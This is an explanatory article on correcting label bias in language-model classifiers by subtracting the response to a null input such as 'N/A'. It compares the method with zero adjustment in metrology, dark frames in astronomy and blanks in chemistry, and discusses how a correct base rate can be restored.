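# Correcting AI Output Bias by Subtracting the Response to a Null Input

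## What subtracting a null response means

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People often turn one into a classifier by asking it a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, and taking the answer with the highest probability. Models commonly favour some answers whatever the review contains, which is called label bias. One way to see it is to replace the review with an empty or meaningless string, called a null input, and look at the answer. A family of methods try to correct this bias by subtracting the model's response to the null input from its responses to real inputs.

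*Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), gives a small example using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt, which is the text given to the model, contained two short reviews with their labels, "Subpar acting." (Negative) and then "Beautiful film." (Positive), followed by a slot for a third review with no label. This is called a few-shot prompt because the model picks up the task from a few worked examples, without retraining. When Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in the slot, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. Since "N/A" expresses no opinion of any film, they take 50% to be the ideal answer and treat the other 11.8 points as an error to remove.

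To remove it, they divide each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer got on the null input. Suppose that some real review gets 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative (these two figures are invented for illustration):

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Null input, "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Real review, before correction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real review, divided by the null input's figures | 0.97 | 1.05 |
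| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The answer flips from Positive to Negative because the model gives Positive 0.60 with the review and slightly more without it, so the review must have moved the model towards Negative.

Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration, and in their tests it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It is contextual because the 61.8% applies only to one prompt. Changing the examples, their order or the layout changes the figure, so the user has to measure the null response again for each new prompt.

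### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

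A classifier needs only a few of these scores. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classification without training examples, describes the usual method, which is to assign each label a single token, run the model once on the prompt, apply softmax to the logits of the label tokens alone, and choose the label with the highest probability. Zhao and colleagues did nearly the same with the words "Positive" and "Negative". They could get only probabilities from OpenAI's interface, so they rescaled those of the label words to add up to 1.

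With two labels there is a handier scale, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Zero means no preference, a positive number favours the first label, and a negative number favours the second. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, point out that the log-odds of two labels equals the difference between their logits exactly, because the total that softmax divides by is the same for both and cancels:

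log-odds = log( p(Positive) / p(Negative) ) = logit(Positive) − logit(Negative)

On the log-odds scale, the division in the table becomes a subtraction. The null input has log-odds of 0.481 and the review has 0.405, so the corrected value is 0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076. This is below zero, so the corrected label is Negative. The null input's 0.481 is the reference response, or zero point.

All of this requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a correction that cannot be used on most closed models for this reason, although anyone can still measure the bias from the final answers. *RBCorr* (2026) presents another correction method with the same restriction. It mentions that one could instead sample many answers from a closed model and estimate the bias from their frequencies,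 though this would probably be somewhat less precise.

### Where label bias comes from

Zhao and colleagues trace the bias to three sources, two of them in the prompt and one in the training data.

GPT-3 tends to repeat labels that are frequent in the prompt, which "Calibrate Before Use" calls majority label bias. On a fact-retrieval task with four solved examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model tested repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its predictions, but the correct answer was one of those four only 24.7% of the time.

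The model also favors answers that appear near the end of the prompt. This recency bias can outweigh the bias toward the most common answer. After three Positive reviews and one final Negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative, on a test set with equal numbers of each. Recency bias also explains why reordering the examples sometimes changes accuracy. In one prompt with two examples, swapping their order reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, which is about chance.

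Common token bias arises because a model is more likely to output words that were frequent in its training text, including when those words serve as labels. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, so frequency explains a good deal of the variation, but far from all of it.

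Later work complicates the first and third of these. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) examined majority label bias in a Llama-3.1-8B model that judged, Yes or No, whether an answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. The answers stayed fixed, and only the four worked examples in the prompt changed. With three Yes examples and one No, the model accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, against 56.5% for a consensus of two human annotators (a second language model settled their disagreements). With one Yes and three No, the model accepted 58.0%, although one would expect a similar shift below the human rate. A second dataset gave the same pattern.

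Their explanation is that the model already leaned towards Yes, so examples pushing towards Yes added to the lean, while the lean offset examples pushing towards No. The evidence is thin in places. The Yes-heavy condition used only one set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types, though runs with a single example showed the same tendency. If the explanation holds, counting the labels in a prompt predicts the bias poorly, and it makes more sense to measure how the model responds to the whole prompt.

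Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. When the labels were "circle" and "square", and eight examples alternated between them so that neither was in the majority, all five models answered "circle" for all 200 inputs. All five had already favoured "circle" before they saw any examples. How common a word was turned out to be a poor predictor of which label a model favoured. Among the cases where a model had collapsed onto one label and one word of the pair was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the model favoured the more frequent word in 7 of 14, no better than chance. The models' logits for the two words, read from a prompt with neither examples nor input, predicted the favoured label in 28 of 37 cases.

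That seems to clash with Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), who found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that the final layer of every model they examined, from four families, contains a single direction that encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The less informative the context, the more strongly a model's prediction lines up with that direction. Both findings can be true, because Liu and colleagues describe a tendency across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, while Guo and Yuan ask about two particular words after the cue "Answer:", where many factors other than token frequency can affect the prediction. Guo and Yuan's result is more useful for correcting a classifier, since it favours measuring the model's output over looking up word counts.

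Zhao and colleagues found that the bias, whatever its source, typically shifted all of GPT-3's probabilities in one direction. For one sentiment prompt, the model gave high probabilities of Positive to good and bad reviews alike, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives. Moving the cut-off to 68% gave 94% accuracy, because the model was already separating good reviews from bad ones, but around the wrong midpoint. Subtraction makes sense for this kind of error because a single constant (an offset) can correct it.

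GPT-3's successors are far more capable, but they still have these biases. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, accuracy rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the preference for popular answers did not shrink. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed this preference. It was weakest, but still present, in o1-mini and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

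### Two meanings of "calibration"

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which about 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean something different. They compare GPT-3 to a voltmeter or a weighing scale whose readings are all shifted and that needs zeroing before use.

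Recent models often do badly on confidence calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks, though the models were underconfident on the easiest ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only 9 of the problems (0.103). The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a problem the model settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

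The two kinds of calibration require different evidence. Checking confidence against accuracy requires a set of cases where the right answer is known. Zeroing a model requires only the null input and a belief about how the model should respond to it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model could split evenly on "N/A" and then assign 99% confidence to real answers that are right 70% of the time. Another model could give Positive 62% on "N/A", which is not an even split, but if 62% of reviews in the population are positive, that output would be perfectly calibrated as a forecast about an unseen review.

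In metrology, the science of measurement, the term for what Zhao and colleagues do is *zero adjustment of a measuring system*. The JCGM's vocabulary of the field defines it as an adjustment that makes the instrument read null when the quantity it measures is zero. In a note to the entry *adjustment of a measuring system*, the JCGM warns against confusing adjustment with calibration, which has to come first. By that standard, "contextual calibration" is a misnomer, though the name is still used.

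### Error or knowledge

An empty scale should read zero, but it is much less clear what a language model should answer when it has nothing to judge. The model's preference on a null input may be an error, like a nonzero reading on an empty scale, in which case it should be subtracted from every response. The preference may also reflect knowledge about which answers are usually right, in which case subtracting it makes the model worse.

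Some null preferences are plainly errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every language model tested leaned towards heads, some heavily, when asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings. A fair coin comes up heads half the time, so subtracting that lean loses nothing useful.

Others look more like knowledge. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) recovered what GPT-4 assumes before it gets any specifics. They fed its inferences back to it in a chain until they reflected its starting assumptions more than the initial question. These assumptions broadly resembled those of people in earlier experiments, for everyday quantities and in tasks on proportions and on cause and effect. That resemblance doesn't make them accurate, but a forecaster with few details is better off with reasonable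 assumptions than with none, so there should be a good reason for any correction that removes them.

Liu and colleagues regard the word-frequency structure in a model's final layer as useful knowledge. They call it "a feature, not a bug", because falling back on common words is sensible when the context offers few clues. But when they weakened this fallback to 65% of its original strength in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model made 14.3% fewer errors on school mathematics problems. Strengthening the fallback made results worse. They repeated the test on nine models, and all nine improved at their best setting, but only two by a statistically significant amount, so the gain may be small or absent for most models.

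*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar compromise in a system that chooses among fixed options and divides out an estimate of its own label bias. The system applies the correction at a strength of 0.75, where 1 would be full subtraction, a value chosen by comparing results with known correct answers. The report also states that the true mix of answers must not be extreme. When nearly all the correct answers are the same, a preference for that answer is mostly right, and removing it lowers accuracy.

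## How measurement science corrects for a zero reading

Chemists and astronomers routinely subtract zero readings, and metrologists have written down the terms and the rules. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the main reference for the terms, is published by the JCGM, a joint committee of international scientific and standards bodies. It divides measurement error into systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and random error, which varies unpredictably. A bias is an estimate of a systematic error. A correction compensates for that estimated error, and may be an amount to add, a factor to multiply by or a value from a table.

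In this vocabulary, "error" always means the measured value minus a reference value. GPT-3's answer to "N/A" is therefore biased only relative to the reference Zhao and colleagues chose, an even split.

Metrologists generally advise correcting for a systematic error once its size is known. NIST, the US measurement institute, strongly recommends doing so for every recognised and significant effect, though it accepts that limited resources sometimes make this impractical. A common alternative is to leave a known bias in place and quote a wider uncertainty, which *Additive or multiplicative corrections* calls poor practice.

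The JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) points out that a corrected result is still an estimate, because the correction is imperfect. NIST distinguishes the size of an error from the uncertainty of its correction. A scale that reads 100 g when empty has a large systematic error, but if its owner knows that offset to within 1 g, subtracting it adds only 1 g of uncertainty.

### Offset, gain and noise

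Many instruments follow a simple model, at least roughly:

reading = gain × quantity + offset + noise

The gain is how much the reading rises for each extra unit of the quantity being measured. The offset is a constant that the instrument adds to every reading, and the noise is the random part of each reading.

When the quantity is zero, the gain drops out of the equation and only offset and noise remain. A zero reading therefore estimates the offset but contains no information about the gain. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg when empty and also overstates every weight by 10%. A 70 kg person sees 79 kg. After zeroing, the scale shows 77 kg, still 7 kg too much. The JCGM calls the error at a true value of zero the "zero error" and warns in a note against confusing it with having no error.

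The model also requires a quantity that can be added and subtracted. The JCGM excludes nominal properties, such as the colour of a paint sample, from measurement. It classes a pain rating from zero to five as an ordinal quantity, whose values have an order but whose differences have no physical meaning. The label Positive is a nominal property, but subtraction makes sense for the log-odds behind it. A score from 1 to 5 that an AI model gives an essay looks more like the pain rating, so subtracting half a point from it needs more justification.

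### Dark frames and flat fields

Telescope cameras show the difference between offset and gain clearly, because each needs its own calibration image. In a CCD, a common type of light sensor, every pixel collects electrons that light has freed, and the camera reports them as counts. Astropy's *Calibration overview*, part of a guide to processing such images, breaks the counts down like this:

raw image = bias + noise + dark current + flat × (sky + stars)

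Here, "bias" means only the fixed level that the camera's electronics add. Dark current consists of electrons freed by heat rather than light. Both are offsets. "Flat" refers to each pixel's sensitivity, or gain.

The astronomer measures the offsets by taking an exposure with the shutter closed, called a dark frame. In an example from the University of Sheffield's *Dealing with CCD data practical considerations*, a 300-second dark frame averaged 370 counts, with 320 from the electronics and 50 from dark current. The astronomer measures the gain by taking an image of something evenly lit, such as the twilight sky. This image is called a flat field. On one sensor that Williams College (2013) describes, pixel sensitivity varied by up to 2% either way.

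Suppose that two pixels both have an offset of 370 counts, that one is 2% more sensitive than average and the other 2% less, and that each receives light worth 1,000 counts:

| | More sensitive pixel | Less sensitive pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 1,390 | 1,350 |
| After subtracting the dark frame | 1,020 | 980 |
| After dividing by the flat field | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the shutter closed, both pixels read 370, so dark frames can't reveal the 40-count difference between them when exposed to light. Massey (1997) draws the same distinction between most calibration images, which remove additive effects, and flat fields, which remove multiplicative ones. A text classifier's gain is how much its log-odds change as the evidence in the input gets stronger. If a prompt made a model respond only weakly to every review, its answer to "N/A" could still be exactly 50%.

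A dark frame is valid only for images taken under the same conditions. Dark current builds up in proportion to exposure time, according to Astropy's *Dark current*, so a 600-second exposure on the Sheffield camera should collect about 100 counts of dark current. Subtracting the 300-second dark frame would leave about 50 of those counts in the image. Dark current also depends on temperature, so course notes from the University of Rochester call for dark frames taken at the same sensor temperature as the target images. They also call for flat fields taken at the same temperature and with the same filter.

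Astropy's *Real dark current* warns against saving time by taking a short dark frame and scaling it up, because a short dark frame contains mostly noise, which scaling up amplifies. Scaling down from a longer dark frame is acceptable on many cameras, but Lowell Observatory requires matching exposure times on one of its detectors because scaling does not work there.

Even a matched dark frame can fail if the offset changes. STScI's *CCD Performance* reports that the dark signal on one of the Hubble telescope's cameras rose and fell with the number of cosmic rays. The effect was negligible for most observations, but those limited by dark current needed special handling. "Hot" pixels, which have unusually high dark current, also kept appearing on that camera, so old dark frames went out of date. Astropy's guide recommends excluding a hot pixel from the analysis if its dark current is not constant.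 The gain can change too. One camera in the guide stopped responding linearly at around 55,000 counts, below its maximum of about 65,500, and the simple model does not hold beyond that point.

The sky term in the equation differs from dark current because the glow of the night sky is real light, which the camera measures correctly. Astronomers subtract it because they want to study the stars, but someone studying light pollution would keep it and subtract the stars. A language model's knowledge of which answers are usually right seems more like sky glow than dark current. Whether to remove it depends on what the user wants to find out, which no test of the instrument can determine.

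### Blanks and the rest of the sample

Chemists call the substance they want to measure the analyte, and everything else in the sample the matrix. They use a blank the way photographers use a dark frame. The JCGM defines a blank indication as a reading from something similar to the sample in which the quantity of interest is assumed to be absent, or does not contribute to the reading. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, is slightly more cautious in its dictionary entry for *blank material*, which specifies none of the analyte "or as little as possible". A material that is both similar to the sample and free of the analyte is often hard to find.

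*Blanks in Method Validation* (Cantwell, 2025), a guide for the European laboratory network Eurachem, describes several kinds of blank. A reagent blank contains only the solvents and chemicals that reach the detector along with a sample. A procedural blank goes through the whole analysis, often with water in place of the matrix. A sample blank is the real matrix without the analyte, such as urine without the drug being measured or meat without hormone residues. Only the sample blank gives a realistic estimate of the interference in a real sample.

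One of the JCGM's examples shows how a blank can correct too little when it lacks other substances found in the sample. Laboratories can measure creatinine, a waste product, in blood plasma by the Jaffé procedure. The result is sound only if the plasma's glucose, urate, ketones and proteins do not influence it. If these substances raise the reading, a blank of water and reagents, which contains none of them, will read too low. The chemist then subtracts too little and reports more creatinine than the plasma contains.

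Putting "N/A" in the review slot is much like using a water blank. The prompt still contains the instructions and worked examples, just as the blank contains the reagents, but it lacks the length, subject and style of a real review. If a model leans towards Positive for long or chatty texts, regardless of the opinion expressed, the response to "N/A" cannot reveal that bias.

Sometimes no sample blank exists. Cantwell notes that pesticide laboratories test for hundreds of substances at once and may be unable to find a food free of them all. Other compounds are so widespread that no uncontaminated matrix exists. The guide suggests using a sample with a low, well-known amount of the analyte and correcting for that amount. The laboratory can also imitate the matrix, for example by dissolving mineral salts in water to make artificial seawater. If neither is possible, it may have to change its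 calibration method, for example to standard addition.

### Standard addition

In standard addition, the chemist adds a known amount of the analyte to a portion of the sample and measures again. The rise in the reading shows the gain in that sample's matrix.

In an invented example, an instrument's reading in pure water rises by 3 for every milligram of analyte. A sample reads 30, which suggests it contains 10 mg. The chemist adds another 10 mg and expects a reading of 60, but gets 50. The added 10 mg raised the reading by 20, so the gain in this sample must be 2 per milligram instead of 3, and the sample originally contained 30 / 2 = 15 mg.

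This works when the matrix changes the gain, which chemists call a rotational effect because it tilts the calibration line. A matrix can also add a constant to every reading, a translational effect. If it adds 6, the two readings become 36 and 56. The rise is still 20, so the chemist still finds the correct gain of 2, but the answer becomes 36 / 2 = 18 mg, which is 3 mg too high. Ellison and Thompson (2008), in *Standard additions*, call this the method's most important limitation. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Standard additions* (2009) warns that textbooks often omit this limitation, and that chemists have to eliminate the other matrix effects first.

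Standard addition corrects for a change the matrix makes to the gain, but not for an offset the matrix adds. Correcting that offset requires a blank that contains the matrix, which a water blank does not, or some way of removing the interfering substances. Laboratories also add a known amount of the substance being measured to check that a method recovers it, and a corrected language model can be checked the same way.

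### When laboratories report the blank instead

Laboratories sometimes use a blank to check a batch of samples instead of subtracting it from the results. *DRAFT TABLES*, a set of quality requirements for US Department of Defense work, requires a method blank in every batch. If the blank contains too much of the analyte, the laboratory must correct the problem and, where required, prepare and analyse the batch again. The threshold is generally the greatest of three amounts: half the smallest amount the method can reliably quantify, a tenth of the amount in any sample, or a tenth of the legal limit. If the laboratory can't repeat the analysis, it marks the affected results with a "B" and explains why.

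A commercial laboratory's guidance, *Laboratory Quality Control Sample*, likewise states that the laboratory does not correct sample data for blanks unless it says otherwise. The laboratory considers a blank insignificant if it is below 10% of the sample's concentration. According to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection, US Environmental Protection Agency guidelines have historically used multiples of the blank, such as 5 or 10 times, to decide which results need a qualification.

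Brooks Rand Labs, which measures trace metals, takes the opposite view and corrects nearly all its data. Its blanks for mercury range from 0.03 to 0.35 nanograms per litre, depending on the batch of reagents, while natural waters often contain less than 1 nanogram per litre. Without subtraction, a large part of the reported mercury could come from the laboratory's own chemicals. As a safeguard, the laboratory runs four blanks with every batch and subtracts their mean only if their standard deviation is small enough.

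These policies can be reconciled because they address different kinds of contamination. Mercury in a reagent enters every tube of the batch in roughly the same amount, so it behaves as an offset. Dirt in a single tube affects only that tube, and subtracting it from the others would introduce an error. Agreement among several blanks is evidence that the contamination is an offset. By the same reasoning, if a model responds to "N/A", an empty string and a row of random words with three very different preferences, it would be better to report the spread than to pick one and subtract it.

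### The uncertainty of a difference

Subtraction removes an offset, but it adds noise, because the blank has noise of its own. Suppose that a sample reads 105 ± 3 and a blank reads 100 ± 3, where the ± figures are standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

uncertainty of the difference = √(3² + 3²) = 4.2

The result is 5 ± 4.2. The uncertainty was about 3% of the original reading, and it is now 85% of the answer.

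In a simulated image of stars from Astropy, subtracting a second image of pure noise of the same strength made the picture noisier and the stars harder to see. For a real camera, according to Williams College, subtracting one dark frame doubles the variance from dark current and sensor readout but doesn't change the variance from the light itself.

Averaging several blanks reduces the blank's noise, which falls with the square root of the number of readings. With nine blanks, the blank's uncertainty falls from 3 to 1, and the result becomes 5 ± √(3² + 1²), or 5 ± 3.2. More blanks hardly help, because the sample's own noise remains. A hundred would give 5 ± 3.0.

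So a small offset may not be worth removing. If the offset were 2 instead of 100, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 with the offset left in and 4.2 after subtracting a single blank. With nine blanks, the error after subtraction would fall to 3.2, so subtracting would again be better.

All this assumes that the two readings have independent errors. If they share an error, for example because the instrument has drifted since morning, subtraction cancels the shared part, so it helps to measure the blank close in time to the sample. The JCGM requires the calculation to include such correlations. If the readings have equal uncertainties, their difference is less uncertain than a single reading only when their correlation is above one half.

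Language models differ from cameras because running the same model on the same "N/A" prompt gives the same, or very nearly the same, probabilities every time. Averaging repeated runs therefore gains almost nothing. The uncertainty comes from the choice of null input, since another equally sensible one might have given different probabilities. Averaging over several null inputs reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they all share.

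### Negative results and detection limits

If a sample contains none of the analyte, the difference between sample and blank still scatters around zero, and about half the results are negative. A result of −3 ± 4.2 is therefore ordinary when the true amount is zero or small, and it should stay in any average. A laboratory that replaced its negative results with zero would report an average of about 1.7 units for samples that contain no analyte.

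A detection limit specifies how large a difference must be to be meaningful. IUPAC (1997) gives a simple version: the mean of the blank readings plus a multiple of their standard deviation, where the multiple depends on the confidence required. The JCGM's definition involves two risks, claiming that the analyte is present when it is absent and claiming that it is absent when it is present. IUPAC recommends a default of 5% for each.

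In the example above, with normally distributed noise and one blank, the chemist should report a detection only if the difference exceeds 1.645 × 4.2, or about 7. The detection limit is about 14, the true amount at which the difference would exceed that threshold 95% of the time. With nine blanks, the two figures fall to 5.2 and 10.4. The measured difference of 5 is below the threshold in both cases, so the chemist would report that the analyte was not detected.

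A classifier normally has no such option. In the earlier worked example, a corrected log-odds of only −0.076 changed the label to Negative. If a different null input had given 0.38 instead of 0.481, the result would have been +0.025 and the label would have stayed Positive. The sign of such a small difference depends as much on the choice of null input as on the review.

### The five conditions

In cameras and laboratories, subtracting a null reading depends on five conditions. These conditions concern only the offset, because a null reading cannot correct the gain.

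1. The null contains none of the quantity. A closed shutter guarantees this for a camera. A language model does not meet the condition automatically, because whatever fills the slot is still text. "N/A" may suggest missing information or a dissatisfied customer, and even an empty slot is an unusual thing to find in a prompt.

2. The instrument is in the same state for the null as for the real reading. Here a language model does fairly well. Its weights do not warm up or age, and the text before the slot is identical in both runs. A new version of the model, like a new prompt, still calls for a new measurement.

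3. The offset does not change with the signal, or with anything else in the sample. A model does not meet this automatically. The mostly one-way shift that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 is encouraging, but it need not be the same size for a long review as for "N/A".

4. The correct reading for the null is known. With no light, the correct reading is zero. No comparable fact about a language model makes 50% the correct answer to "N/A", so the figure has to come from knowledge of the population or from the purpose of the measurement.

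5. The null reading is precise enough for the difference to mean something. A model can appear to meet this condition, because repeated runs agree to several decimal places. They agree only about one null input, however, and the user has to try others to find out how far the reference response moves.

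## The arithmetic of the correction and the base rate it assumes

Anyone subtracting a null response has to choose a scale to subtract on and a target, which is what the null response should have been. For a classifier with two labels, the scale usually makes no difference, but the choice of target can lower accuracy from 90% to 75%.

### Dividing, subtracting and the decision boundary

As in the film-review example, dividing by the null input's probabilities is the same as subtracting on a log scale:

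log( p / p_null ) = log p − log p_null

Subtracting the raw probabilities, p − p_null, is a different operation, but with two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, both operations always give the same label. That label is Positive when p(Positive) is higher than it was on the null input, so the "N/A" prompt moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%. Guo and Yuan point out that several published corrections have this form. They all give Positive when the log-odds exceed a reference value, and differ only in whether that value comes from a null input, random words or the average over a batch.

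The two operations can disagree when the model gives some probability to other words and the labels' probabilities have not been rescaled to add up to 1. For example, the null input might get 0.4 for Positive and 0.1 for Negative, while a review gets 0.6 and 0.2. If each input is a point on a graph, with p(Negative) on the horizontal axis and p(Positive) on the vertical axis, the classifier labels an input Positive when its point is above the boundary line.

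| | Boundary line | Height of the line at p(Negative) = 0.2 | Answer for the review, at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | p(Positive) = p(Negative) | 0.2 | Positive |
| Division | p(Positive) = 4 × p(Negative) | 0.8 | Negative |
| Subtraction | p(Positive) = p(Negative) + 0.3 | 0.5 | Positive |

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes division as rotating the line around the origin and subtraction as shifting it without changing its slope. This contrast depends on the axes, because if they show log-probabilities, division also shifts the line, by log 4. The paper uses the same symbol for logits and probabilities, so anyone implementing its formulas has to check which scale is meant.

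With three or more labels, division and subtraction can select different labels even after rescaling. Suppose the null input gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a real input gets 0.60, 0.14 and 0.26. The third label scores highest under division (1.3, against 1.2 for the first), but the first scores highest under subtraction (0.10, against 0.06 for the third).

Zhao and colleagues tried both division and subtraction. They found division more accurate for classification and subtraction more accurate for generating text, where they corrected the probabilities of all 50,000 or so possible first tokens. They don't explain the difference, but rare words are a likely reason. If one word's probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million and another's rises from 0.3 to 0.9, division gives the rare word a score of 100 and the common word a score of 3. Subtraction gives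 the rare word less than a millionth and the common word 0.6. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, also found that division generally did worse than subtraction when applied across the vocabulary, though there even subtraction mostly did worse than no correction.

### Evidence plus prior

Bayes' rule gives the correction a meaning. In log-odds form it reads:

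log( p(Positive | text) / p(Negative | text) ) = log( p(text | Positive) / p(text | Negative) ) + log( p(Positive) / p(Negative) )

or, for short, log-odds = evidence + prior. The ratio inside the evidence term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is among positive reviews than among negative ones. The prior is how strongly the model favours Positive before it gets any text.

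If a null input contains no evidence, the model's log-odds on it are its prior, and subtracting them leaves only the evidence. Using the evidence alone is correct when both answers are equally common in the population. Otherwise, the resulting probabilities are wrong, and so are the decisions on inputs whose evidence favors the less common answer too weakly to outweigh the true base rate. By setting a 50% target for "N/A", Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier will be given as many positive reviews as negative ones.

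The full formula in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) multiplies each label's probability by the label's true base rate and divides by the model's own base rate for that label. The paper then explicitly assumes that the true base rates are equal across labels, because a handful of examples is too few to estimate them, and notes that earlier methods typically did the same.

The paper also tests whether a wrong prior is the main problem. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, classified film reviews after seeing four worked examples in various mixes and orders. Its average F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, barely reached 0.8. Yet it typically ranked a random positive review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time. A wrong prior would produce this result, because adding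 a constant to every log-odds changes the labels but not the ranking. The result does not rule out a wrong gain, because stretching or shrinking the evidence also leaves the ranking unchanged.

### What it costs to remove a correct prior

Suppose a model sorts messages into routine and urgent. For both kinds, the evidence in a message indicates the correct label 75% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The model's prior is 9 to 1 in favour of routine.

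When a message looks routine, the raw model's odds are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1 for routine. When it looks urgent, they are 9 / 3 = 3 to 1, still for routine. The raw model therefore answers "routine" every time. The corrected model drops the 9 and follows the evidence. Here is how they do on 1,000 messages:

| | Raw model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| **900 routine, 100 urgent** | | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
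| Urgent messages found (recall) | 0 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 225 |
| **500 routine, 500 urgent** | | |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Urgent messages found (recall) | 0 of 500 | 375 of 500 |
| False alarms | 0 | 125 |

In the 90/10 population the model's prior was right, and removing it lowers accuracy by 15 points. The corrected model might still be preferable, because the raw one never finds an urgent message. The corrected model finds 75 but also raises 225 false alarms, which is worth it if missing an urgent message is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

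Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. Many papers on these corrections instead report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the 90/10 population, the raw model's macro-F1 is 0.47 and the corrected model's is 0.61. A study that reports only macro-F1 can therefore show a clear gain from a correction that increases the number of mistakes.

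### Putting the true base rate back

If the user knows the true base rate, the repair is simple:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − model's prior + log-odds of the true base rate

In the 90/10 population the last two terms cancel, which restores the raw model, while in the 50/50 population the last term is zero, which gives the fully corrected model. Using a partial correction strength amounts to guessing that the base rate lies between these two. At a strength of 0.75, which AnyJev uses, a 9 to 1 prior shrinks to about 1.7 to 1, which suits a population with 63% routine messages.

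The same formula works for any number of labels. Each label's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its true base rate to the old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply it to medical studies that train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Suppose the classifier gives a new patient an 80% chance of disease, but only 10% of the population has it. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for disease and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for no disease, which rescale to a 31% chance of disease.

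Often nobody knows the true base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data by repeating two steps:

1. Correct every output using the current guess at the base rate, starting from the old one.
2. Average the corrected outputs and use the result as the next guess.

This is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating the values that make the observed data most probable. In the 90/10 population, 700 of the 1,000 messages look routine (675 that are and 25 that are not). Starting from an even prior, the model gives these 700 a 75% chance of being routine and the other 300 a 25% chance, for an average of 60%. The next three rounds raise the average to 67%, 72% and 76%, and it eventually settles at 90%. The first average is far too low because every uncertain answer still partly reflects the even prior.

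An older method solves for the base rate directly, but requires labelled examples to measure how often the classifier is right. If the evidence points the right way 75% of the time, the share of messages that look routine is 0.25 + 0.5 × base rate. Setting this to 0.7 again gives a base rate of 90%. Saerens and colleagues found that EM's estimates were usually closer to the true base rate, although the two methods led to similar classification accuracy.

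They tested EM on medical data by training small neural networks on balanced sets and applying them to sets where one class made up 20% of cases. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. Using the true base rates would have given 78.3% and 79.1%. In a simulation where the base rate had not changed, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore advise first testing whether the data are significantly more probable under the new base rate than under the old one. In the simulation, this test detected every change in base rate and produced no false positives.

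The method assumes that there are enough new data, that the inputs within each class look the same as before, and that the model's probabilities are about right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a newer method that updates its estimate one case at a time but still relies on the second assumption. If routine messages become angrier after a price rise, more of them will look urgent, and the method will overestimate how many messages are urgent.

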